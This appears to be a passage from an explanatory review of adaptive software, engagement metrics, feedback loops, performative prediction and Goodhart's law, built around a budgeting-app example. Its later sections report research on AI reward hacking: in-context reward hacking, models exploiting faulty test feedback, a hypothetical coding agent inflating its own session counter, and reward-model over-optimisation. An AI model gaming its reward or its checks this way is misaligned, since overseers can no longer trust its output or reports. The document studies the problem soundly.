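Moreish content can also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose each card's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The user's benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is roughly 0.55 and she views about six cards. Up to that point, longer visits mean a happier user. A company that maximises the length of visits would extend them to about 14 cards, by which point her benefit has fallen to zero.

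Content that maximises engagement can also fail users who never act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants to know how to pair earphones and has to watch several poor videos instead of one good one. In the budgeting app, a savings screen that takes three visits to understand would produce more sessions than a clear one. In the model, however, maximising engagement is nearly right for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

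Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a menu of suggestions, which is closer to interface design. Each added suggestion gives the reflective self a better choice but might also tempt the impulsive self. The number of suggestions that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than is best for the user. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where adding options makes the user better off and shortens the session.

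The paper is theoretical and does not estimate p, q or v for any real product. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right. If the user got some pleasure from the last four cards, she lost less than the table suggests. Somebody who thinks impulsive pleasures count for as much as considered ones could reject the reflective self's judgement entirely. But the central result, that visit length cannot distinguish the two nine-card feeds, doesn't depend on exact numbers. Other behaviour might distinguish them. If visits get longer while fewer people visit, or if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, the content is probably moreish. Asking users would help too, although survey answers are far scarcer than logs.

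### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

The budgeting app records ten sessions a week for each of two users. One is planning a house move and checks each large purchase against her budget. The other is worried about money, so he looks at his balance, feels better for an hour and looks again. If the app adds a balance alert and both users go up to twelve sessions, the signal improves equally for both, though the planner may have gained only a little and the worried user is probably worse off.

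More detailed logs would help only partly. The app could record that the worrier never leaves the balance screen, but a planner who keeps her budget in a spreadsheet and needs only her balance would never leave it either. People's behaviour depends on their goals, beliefs, habits, abilities and mood, and on the options in front of them. An adaptive system observes only the behaviour and must infer the causes, but many combinations of causes can produce the same behaviour. A user who spends his whole salary every month may want to save but be bad at it, or he may not care about saving.

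Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move an estimate:

odds of worry against planning, after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if worried ÷ chance of the data if planning)

If ten sessions a week are equally common among worriers and planners, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same, however many weeks of data the company collects. If weeks of balance-only sessions occur for 60% of worriers and 20% of planners, observing one such week changes even odds to three to one that the user is a worrier. But the company can know those percentages only if someone has already found out which users were worried, and it can't learn that from session logs alone. It can't learn it from an A/B test either, since the test measures whether a change caused more sessions and not why people came.

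### Goals inferred by language models

Language models have this kind of outside knowledge, because they have learnt from a vast amount of text what people in various situations are usually trying to do. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses this knowledge to build a running description of a computer's user. The system takes in emails or screenshots and writes short statements about the person, each with a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new observations arrive, it retrieves earlier statements on the same subject and revises them.

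In one of the paper's examples, the system records with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system concludes that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises its confidence to 10. The screenshots support the claim that the user looks at recipes, but "distracted" adds the judgement that the user ought to have been writing, and seeing the same behaviour again does little to confirm that judgement. Members of the team disagree, partly in jest, about whether a user model should serve a user's wish to finish a paper or the enjoyment they would get from procrastinating.

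Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged 76% of the sampled statements about themselves to be accurate. Every statement with the highest confidence was correct. Versions of the system without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%. Some of the statements, such as that a person values their privacy, would be true of most people, so 76% accuracy does not mean the system had learnt much about the individual.

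The full system's stated confidence was more reliable than that of the version without retrieval. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval. That is a large improvement, but giving every statement a 76% chance would have scored about 0.18. In a second test, five people let the system observe their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79%, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than a constant 50%. The system's stated confidence was too low, which is safer than too high for software that acts on what it infers.

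Data from a user's account can mislead when the user did not produce it. In the email study, the system inferred an interest from a phishing email that a participant had received, and gave that inference fairly high confidence. Another participant said that the emails in their account were not representative of their life. The screen study missed whatever people did on their phones. Its participants were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, because few strangers would install such software.

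*Just-In-Time Objectives* tries to infer only what a person is trying to do right now. The paper defines a goal as what the user intends over a window of time, and an objective as that goal in a form a system can optimise. A model lists several likely goals from a single screenshot and weights each from 1 to 10. The highest-weighted objective then guides what the system generates and which candidate it selects. One participant submitted a draft handbook for teaching assistants with an unresolved comment about clarifying their role. Given the inferred objective of improving the role description, the model proposed a tool for adding concrete examples of the assistants' responsibilities, whereas without an objective it proposed a tool for comparing courses.

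The team tested this with 14 people and then with 205 recruited online. In both studies, participants rated about three quarters of the objectives as accurate or very accurate. The larger study also asked participants which goal mattered most, letting them pick one of the model's three top candidates, shown in random order, or write their own. They picked the candidate with the highest weight in 42.9% of cases, the next in 29.5% and the last in 25.4%. A random guess among the three would have matched their choice about a third of the time. Several descriptions of a goal can be accurate at once, so a system can infer objectives that users rate as accurate and still pursue one they consider secondary.

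The inferred objectives improved the output. In the small study, people preferred suggestions made with an objective to those from the same model without one in 71% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the type of suggestion. The range in the larger study was 66% to 71%, but there the system used the goal that the participant had picked, so these figures do not measure how well inference works on its own. Participants also chose which screenshots to send, and in the larger study they were told to choose moments when AI help might be useful. The budgeting app has a harder problem because it must infer a months-long goal from visits that last only seconds.

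### How far people's tastes agree

Knowing a user's goal doesn't settle what the screen should look like, because people often disagree about which design is better. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens generated by language models. On average, two people picked the same screen 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for screens such as logins, camera controls and media players, at 54% to 57%.

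Some of this disagreement could be noise. To check, the researchers asked 13 of the participants to explain their choices on 106 of the most divisive pairs. They kept 93% of their earlier choices, but they could see those choices, which may have encouraged consistency. Their reasons followed patterns. Some people wanted dark screens and others light ones, some favoured simple layouts and others complete ones, and two people who both liked pictures could differ on whether readability mattered more than polish.

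Peng and colleagues then tried to predict a new person's choices by giving more weight to earlier participants who had chosen similarly. The method was right 61.1% of the time with no information about the new person, and 62.1% of the time after that person had made eight comparisons, which take two or three minutes. Nearly all the accuracy came from what other people liked.

In a live test with 12 new people, the same method picked screens that won 60% of comparisons. Screens picked from the same candidates by a language model, using the person's written description of their tastes, won 51%. This is some evidence for revealed preference, since people who described themselves as minimalists sometimes chose dense layouts when the extra information was useful. Peng and colleagues attribute the advantage to the eight comparisons, but their method also used thousands of judgements from earlier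 participants, and the live test did not try those judgements without the newcomer's choices. The study measured which screen people liked, and they may work better with a different one. In the SUPPLE experiment, layouts based on people's preferences saved much less time than layouts based on their measured abilities.

### Engagement compared with stated preferences

Social media provide a large-scale test of the revealed-preference argument, because their ranking algorithms predict what each person will click on, reply to or linger over. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the feed Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

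Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked posts only slightly higher than posts from a list sorted by time, which uses no prediction of interest. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). For political posts, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so by the revealed-preference argument users should have clearly preferred it.

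Milli and colleagues next built an alternative feed for each person from the ten posts that person had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but hostility fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say about a post is closer to a request than to a considered goal, and somebody who wants to be well informed may still ask not to see the other side's posts. The result might also differ with a larger pool of posts, since the engagement algorithm had selected about half of this one.

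The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only brief samples of their feeds. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reported similar evidence using a different measure. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared each person's ranking of basic values, such as tradition or caring, with the values that a language model identified in the posts. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match, and −1 that they are opposite. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly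 positive.

The audit also found that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values much better than others. Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with users' stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely correlated with them, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, though these comparisons rest on 961 actions by 149 people. Following an account is a deliberate choice, while a reply may be an angry reaction. Yet Epstein and colleagues report that X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect that people reply to posts that offend their values and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they have not tested this causally.

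## Feedback loops between software and its users

A feedback loop is a cycle in which the software's actions change the data it learns from next. If Epstein and colleagues are right about replies on X, they have found one. Every adaptation loop is a feedback loop in this sense, and whether it helps users depends on the kind of data it produces.

### Three kinds of loop

Designers intend a corrective loop, in which users' behaviour reveals the software's mistakes and the next version fixes them. If the budgeting app moves the bank balance to a second screen and most users then go straight to that screen, the next version can move the balance back. This works only for mistakes that show up in the data.

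In a self-confirming loop, the software records responses only to what it chose to show, so it may never collect the data that would prove it wrong. Suppose the budgeting app can put either a spending chart or a savings target at the top of the home screen. In the long run, users would tap the chart 30% of the time and the target 40% of the time. The app tries each ten times. Three people tap the chart and, by chance, only two tap the target, so the app shows everybody the chart from then on. After a million more showings, its estimate for the chart is very close to 30%, but its estimate for the target is still 20%. Nothing in the logs points to an error, because the app's predictions are accurate for everything it shows. Bandit algorithms reduce this risk by continuing to try options that have little data.

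In a user-adjustment loop, people change their behaviour in response to the software, which then learns from the changed behaviour. For example, users of a budgeting app who get a reminder every evening may stop checking their budget unprompted. The app then records that they open it only when reminded, which seems to justify the reminders.

Some people make such adjustments on purpose. Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and gave participants different information about how its recommendations worked and different incentives to influence them. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour to steer recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to receive too much of it later. A system that treats ignored content as disliked would misjudge these users' taste. The survey relies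 on self-reports, so it is weak evidence of how often people do this in practice.

The same log can fit more than one kind of loop, but developers can use experiments to tell them apart. If the budgeting app shows the savings target to a random group of users and they tap it far more than predicted, the low prediction came from a self-confirming loop. If the company stops sending reminders to a random group and those users gradually start checking their budget unprompted again, the reminders had changed their behaviour.

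### How long a loop takes

People who control a computer with their eyes usually select something by looking at it for about 600 milliseconds. Some systems adjust this delay by measuring how soon the person looks away after the selection. Somebody who looks away at once was probably ready earlier, so the system can shorten the wait. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) uses this as an example of a very short feedback loop, based on events from the last second or so. Games that adapt their difficulty to the player's heart rate use data from the last tens of seconds or minutes, and daily traffic forecasts use data from the last few hours. A newsfeed may use months or even years of reading history.

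MacKenzie measures how far back a system looks, which can differ from how often it changes. A newsfeed might update after every click and still give some weight to an article somebody read last winter. Systems usually give older activity less weight. In MacKenzie's example, recent news about volcanoes suits a reader who likes the subject, but less so if they haven't opened a story about it for eight months.

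Short feedback loops are easier to get right. An eye-tracking system can observe hundreds of selections in an hour, and little else changes between an adjustment and its result. A newsfeed takes months to learn a reader's habits, and in that time the news, the reader's life and the feed itself all change. Users also have time to form new habits, which the system may mistake for preferences they had all along.

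Problems also arise when the software changes much faster than anyone can observe progress towards the goal. If the budgeting app releases a new version every week and an effect on savings takes six months to appear, the company will struggle to work out which of about 26 versions helped. It can count sessions within a week, however, so it will base its changes on sessions. MacKenzie complains that most research on adaptive systems is vague about the timing of the loop or uses only simulated data. This is a particular problem with commercial products, whose algorithms are usually secret. Without the timing, a reader can't judge whether a study lasted long enough for users to adjust.

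### Retraining on data that the software has changed

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. When a model's data keep changing, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges and which model it converges to.

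The budgeting app's reminders provide a simple case. Each week, the app estimates from users' behaviour how many reminders they want, then sends that number. Before it has sent any, the estimate is two, which is also what users want. Each weekly reminder then raises the apparent demand by 0.5, because people who have just had a reminder open the app more and seem keener. The rule for retraining is therefore:

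next week's reminders = 2 + 0.5 × this week's reminders

The app sends two reminders, then three, then 3.5 on average, and settles at four. At that point it predicts a demand for four, sends four and measures a demand for four. Its predictions are accurate and retraining changes nothing, yet it sends twice as many reminders as users first wanted. Users might still benefit if the extra reminders help them save, but the calculation does not include saving, so it cannot show whether they do.

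The outcome depends on how strongly people respond. The table shows the average number of weekly reminders after each round of retraining.

| Change in apparent demand per reminder | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | settles at 4 |
| +0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.42 | 6.88 | 8.19 | settles at 20 |
| +1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | grows without limit |
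| +1.5 | 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 16.25 | 26.38 | grows ever faster |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.38 | settles at 1.33 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | alternates for ever |

When the response exceeds 1, each extra reminder produces more than one further reminder in the next round. In reality the growth would stop, because users would mute the app or the company would impose a cap. The cap would then determine how many reminders people get, regardless of the model's estimate of what they want. A response just below 1 is also worrying, because the loop settles at ten times the original demand. The negative rows describe users who find reminders annoying. The app sends them fewer, they recover, and it sends more again.

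Perdomo and colleagues treat the general case. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that result when a company uses that model. Retraining then follows the rule:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest expected error on D(θ(current))

A stable point is a model that is already the best one for the data it produces, like the app that sends four reminders. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

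ε < γ/β

ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that they can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is a lower bound on how strongly the loss, the formula that penalises errors, curves upwards around its minimum. β is an upper bound on how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be below 1. In the first row of the table, ε is 0.5, and the distance to the stable point halves each round, from 2 to 1 to 0.5.

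If ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining can fail to converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, also states that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge, so a company that doesn't know its users' sensitivity cannot tell from the theorem whether it will. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Reminders probably violate this assumption, since someone who has received them for a year may respond differently from a new user.

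Sudden responses from users can also keep predictions from settling. Suppose the app shows a savings tip only if it predicts at least a 50% chance that people will read it. If everybody gets bored once the tip appears daily and looks for it once it has gone, the prediction will keep swinging between 0 and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps often arise in practice when people act on a prediction only above some threshold.

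Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. The last row of the table shows an example in which the app averages the demand from its last two rounds. It sends 2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 0.75 reminders, and then settles at 1. Averaging does not help when the response is +1.5, because the number of reminders keeps growing.

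A stable model can have a larger error than another model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error once its own influence on the data is counted. They show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time and heads comes up 75% of the time, while the optimal model predicts 83% and gets 77%. The optimal model's prediction is further from the true odds, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the prediction has made the coin less random. A system that takes its own influence into account can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, which is one route to deliberate influence on preferences. In the reminder example, the optimal model also sends four reminders, since its error there is zero, so neither stability nor optimality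 brings the app back to two.

### Simulated recommenders

Researchers have mostly studied self-confirming loops in simulations, where they know what users really want. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user picked one new item, based on a nearly complete knowledge of their own tastes and the item's rank in a list of recommendations. Four recommenders used common methods, such as ranking by popularity or matching users with similar histories. A fifth recommended at random, and an ideal one used the exact value of each item to each user.

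Chaney and colleagues either trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, or retrained them at every step after the tenth. They measured the overlap between similar users' choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then returned to that level. With repeated retraining, it kept rising under all four common methods, and users gained no corresponding value from the items they chose. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

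The users' underlying tastes did not become more alike, because this simulation held them fixed. The recommenders learned from choices that their own lists had influenced, so their estimates of taste included the effect of the lists. Real people know less about unfamiliar items than the simulated users did, and often return to the same items, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) made the opposite assumption, that recommendations change what people want. In their simulation, clicking on an item typically raised the user's interest in it, and ignoring the item lowered it. They compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Under every recommender except a random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the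 five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests caused faster drift than two bandit algorithms, which had to use some of their choices to learn what the user liked.

Even random recommendations caused drift, though much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues found that continued exploration and a growing supply of new items worked best against it. However, adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge made the drift worse, because the randomness led it to items that were even more reinforcing.

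The drift in this study follows largely from the assumption that interest feeds on itself. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

With k = −0.5 and b = 2, this is the reminder calculation, and interest settles at 4. Interest settles whenever people tire often enough of what they see that k lies between −2 and 0, but it grows without limit if k is above zero. The simulation shows how a recommender can speed up or slow down self-reinforcing interest, but experiments are needed to test whether real interests behave that way.

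*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation based on more realistic data, from records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm. The simulation covered two years of use with monthly retraining, and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. At the end of the Last.fm simulation, people who followed recommendations more often had spread their listening more evenly across artists. But each person's consumption became more concentrated over time, however often they followed recommendations.

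Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but it also occurred at their lowest rate, which was zero. There, it must come from how the simulation models independent choice. The simulation draws 40% of the candidates from the person's most frequent past choices and another 40% from popular items, which favours repetition. The comparison between rates is better evidence of what recommenders do. On Amazon, the most extreme of the eight recommenders raised the inequality of sales between products from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means that one product gets all the sales. Others had much smaller effects, and on Last.fm the change was mild throughout.

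Researchers can also correct the data. If the budgeting app showed the savings target to one user in ten, they can count each response to it ten times to make up for the target's rarity. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) reports that, in a simulated recommender of academic papers, retraining steadily reduced the share of papers from outside the reader's own field, and that a correction for exposure kept the share stable. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose a related method that adjusts for the recommender's own earlier predictions. Weighting cannot help with an option that the app never showed, because there are no responses to weight.

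### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Evidence from real platforms is scarcer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large experiment conducted in 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

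The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group received a sleep video, against 2.3% of the second. The first group used the app 14.75% more at night instead of going to bed, and 2.18% more overall. Their night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The increase in overall use lasted about six weeks.

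Luo and colleagues explain this with a self-confirming loop, which the campaign accidentally broke. The recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users liked them and continued to show few. When the campaign forced it to show these videos, people responded, and the recommender changed their feeds. In the following weeks, the feeds of the first group contained slightly more celebrity entertainment, games and anime, and less content about books and news. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in earlier feeds gained the most.

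Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased night-time use. The explanation is less certain because the experiment did not randomly switch the recommender's learning on or off. The changes in the feeds were also small. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04% in the weeks after the campaign, although this average includes the many users who never received a sleep video. Users also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which could be due to better recommendations or a new habit of staying up late. Luo and colleagues also consider whether the videos worked as advertisements for celebrity content, but argue that the recommender's learning fits the evidence better.

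If they are right, breaking a self-confirming loop does not necessarily help users. The recommender learned more about what would keep people watching, but the campaign was meant to get them to sleep. More exploration helps the budgeting app only if the signal it explores with is close enough to the goal.

Other field studies give mixed results on whether recommenders narrow people's choices. Barlacchi and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations broadened what individuals consumed while concentrating demand on fewer products, and others in which recommendations made people's listening less varied. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens, where both recommendations and viewing narrowed over time, and one of Facebook, where people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the views they encountered. These differences are not surprising, since the simulated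 results also depend heavily on the recommender and the product, but they do rule out the claim that every such loop narrows people's choices.

### Loops through a model's context

A language model can be part of a feedback loop without retraining, because its output depends on its context, the text it receives along with a request. Suppose the budgeting app uses a model to write tonight's reminder, and supplies last week's reminders with the share of users who opened each. If 5% opened "Your budget is ready" and 12% opened "You are overspending", the model will probably write another warning. That warning and its open rate go into the context for the next evening. After two weeks, users may get nothing but warnings, although the model's weights have not changed and nobody asked for warnings.

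Pan and colleagues described loops of this kind in 2024 and called the harmful cases in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its output and another judged it. The judge's score could keep rising while the true quality fell. Another survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), warns of the same problem when a single model both writes and judges, since it may produce whatever suits the way it judges.

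More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with feedback from test cases, some of which were wrong. The models could revise their code but not the tests. Even the latest models in the study often exploited the faulty feedback and departed from the task. Training on deliberately corrupted feedback reduced some of this behaviour but did not remove it. A misleading metric can have much the same effect as a faulty test on coding agents that change products in response to usage data.

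Accurate feedback does not guarantee a good correction. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measured how well GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models solved problems when a teacher model commented on their attempts over several turns. All four made only limited use of the comments, though GPT-5 generally gained more than the best Gemini model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tasks also had correct answers, which a teacher could explain. Users of a budgeting app seldom explain why they ignored a reminder, and a low opening rate does not show whether it was dull, badly timed or unwelcome.

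A loop through context can run many times an hour, much faster than one that waits for retraining. It is also easier to stop, since clearing the context removes whatever the model picked up, unless the software has saved notes for later sessions. But clearing the context does not undo changes in users' habits. If two weeks of warnings have led users to ignore anything milder, they may still open only warnings after the context is cleared.

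## How optimisation exploits the measured signal

Sessions per week may be a fair guide to saving as long as nobody tries to raise them. Once the budgeting app redesigns itself to get more sessions, it also adopts changes that increase sessions without increasing savings. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

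People use the term "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The budgeting app could suffer from all four at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Four ways for a signal to fail

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that recruits by height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. The same problem arises if the budgeting app generates hundreds of home screens and keeps the one that brings the most sessions. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky in its test or attracts people for reasons unrelated to saving.

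A short calculation shows how far to discount the winner. Let each design's score be its true value to users plus noise, both spread around zero in a bell curve. The true value has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The noise is independent of it and has a variance of 3. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the noise behaves like the sum of three separate errors with a variance of 1 each. The score is then the sum of four quantities that are statistically alike, only one of which is the true value. If the winner scores 4, each of the four has contributed 1 on average:

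expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise) = 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1

A company that took the score at face value would expect four times the benefit it gets. A bigger test reduces only the noise that comes from chance. If part of the noise, with a variance of 2, comes from real but irrelevant attractions, such as a pretty animation, even an infinitely large test leaves the winner's expected value at a third of its score.

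*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because the company can use Bayes' rule to discount each score. Discounting matters most when some scores are noisier than others. A design that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, so it is a better choice than the design that scored 4. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the gap is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

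With bell-curve noise, selecting for higher scores still helps, since a design that scores 8 has an expected value of 2. Noise with more frequent extreme values can remove this benefit. Suppose a few home screens contain bugs that log between ten and ten thousand extra sessions. The more screens the company tests, the more likely it is that the winner is the one with the worst bug, and its expected value is that of a screen picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how often extreme gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

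The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the signal beyond its observed range. Suppose that opening the app s times a week adds 20s − s² pounds to a user's monthly savings. Users with one to five sessions gain £19, £36, £51, £64 and £75, which is close to a straight line rising by £14 per session. That line predicts a gain of £287 at 20 sessions, but the true gain is zero, because it peaks at ten sessions and then falls. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of error model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship is different at the extremes. For example, somebody who opens the app 40 times a week may be checking whether a payment has bounced.

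In the causal variant, the company changes something that was related to the goal only because a third factor influenced both. People who are determined to save open the app often and also spend less. If notifications get everybody else to open it just as often, sessions rise, but nobody becomes more determined to save. In the crudest form, the company manipulates the metric directly, as a teacher would by changing the marks on a test. The company behind the budgeting app would do this if it logged people out after a minute so that one visit counted as two sessions.

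The adversarial variant needs a second party with aims of its own. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to claim it. If the budgeting app entered users in a prize draw for each session, some would open and close it repeatedly to get more entries. A coding agent that earns its reward from sessions, and can also edit the code that counts them, could similarly inflate the count.

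*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that the original law does not seem to have been about regressional effects. The first objection has some force, because an adversary works through the other mechanisms. An agent that alters the session counter does the same thing as the one-minute log-out. But prevention depends on whether the company made a single mistake or somebody keeps looking for new ways round its fixes.

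### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means raising a signal past the point where doing so still serves the goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with a numerical example how this can happen even when the signal looks reliable. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The score also counts an irrelevant quality in which the bad answer excels, so the bad answer scores highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

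Anyone checking ordinary output would find that the better of the two common answers scores higher. Now suppose the budgeting app writes its reminders this way and uses best-of-n sampling, which means that it drafts n reminders and sends the one with the highest score. The averages follow from the probabilities:

| Drafts per reminder | 1 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
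| Average true acceptability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Picking the highest-scoring draft mainly filters out mediocre reminders when there are only a few to choose from, but when there are many, the pick is nearly always a bad one. The top score keeps rising as drafts are added, so a company that watched only the score would see steady improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the small reward models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell,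 according to these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

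Larger reward models and more data gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant, because regressional error alone could never turn a gain into a loss if the noise follows a bell curve. They also analyse the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh feedback k times during optimisation, as adaptive software can. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score. This reduces the decline but does not remove the regressional error. Because the gain is logarithmic, going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

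The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels may also differ from what people intend, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. In the budgeting app, the gold score would correspond to actual sessions, and the curves would not include the further gap between sessions and savings.

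*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The newest work asks how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a simple rule:

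largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

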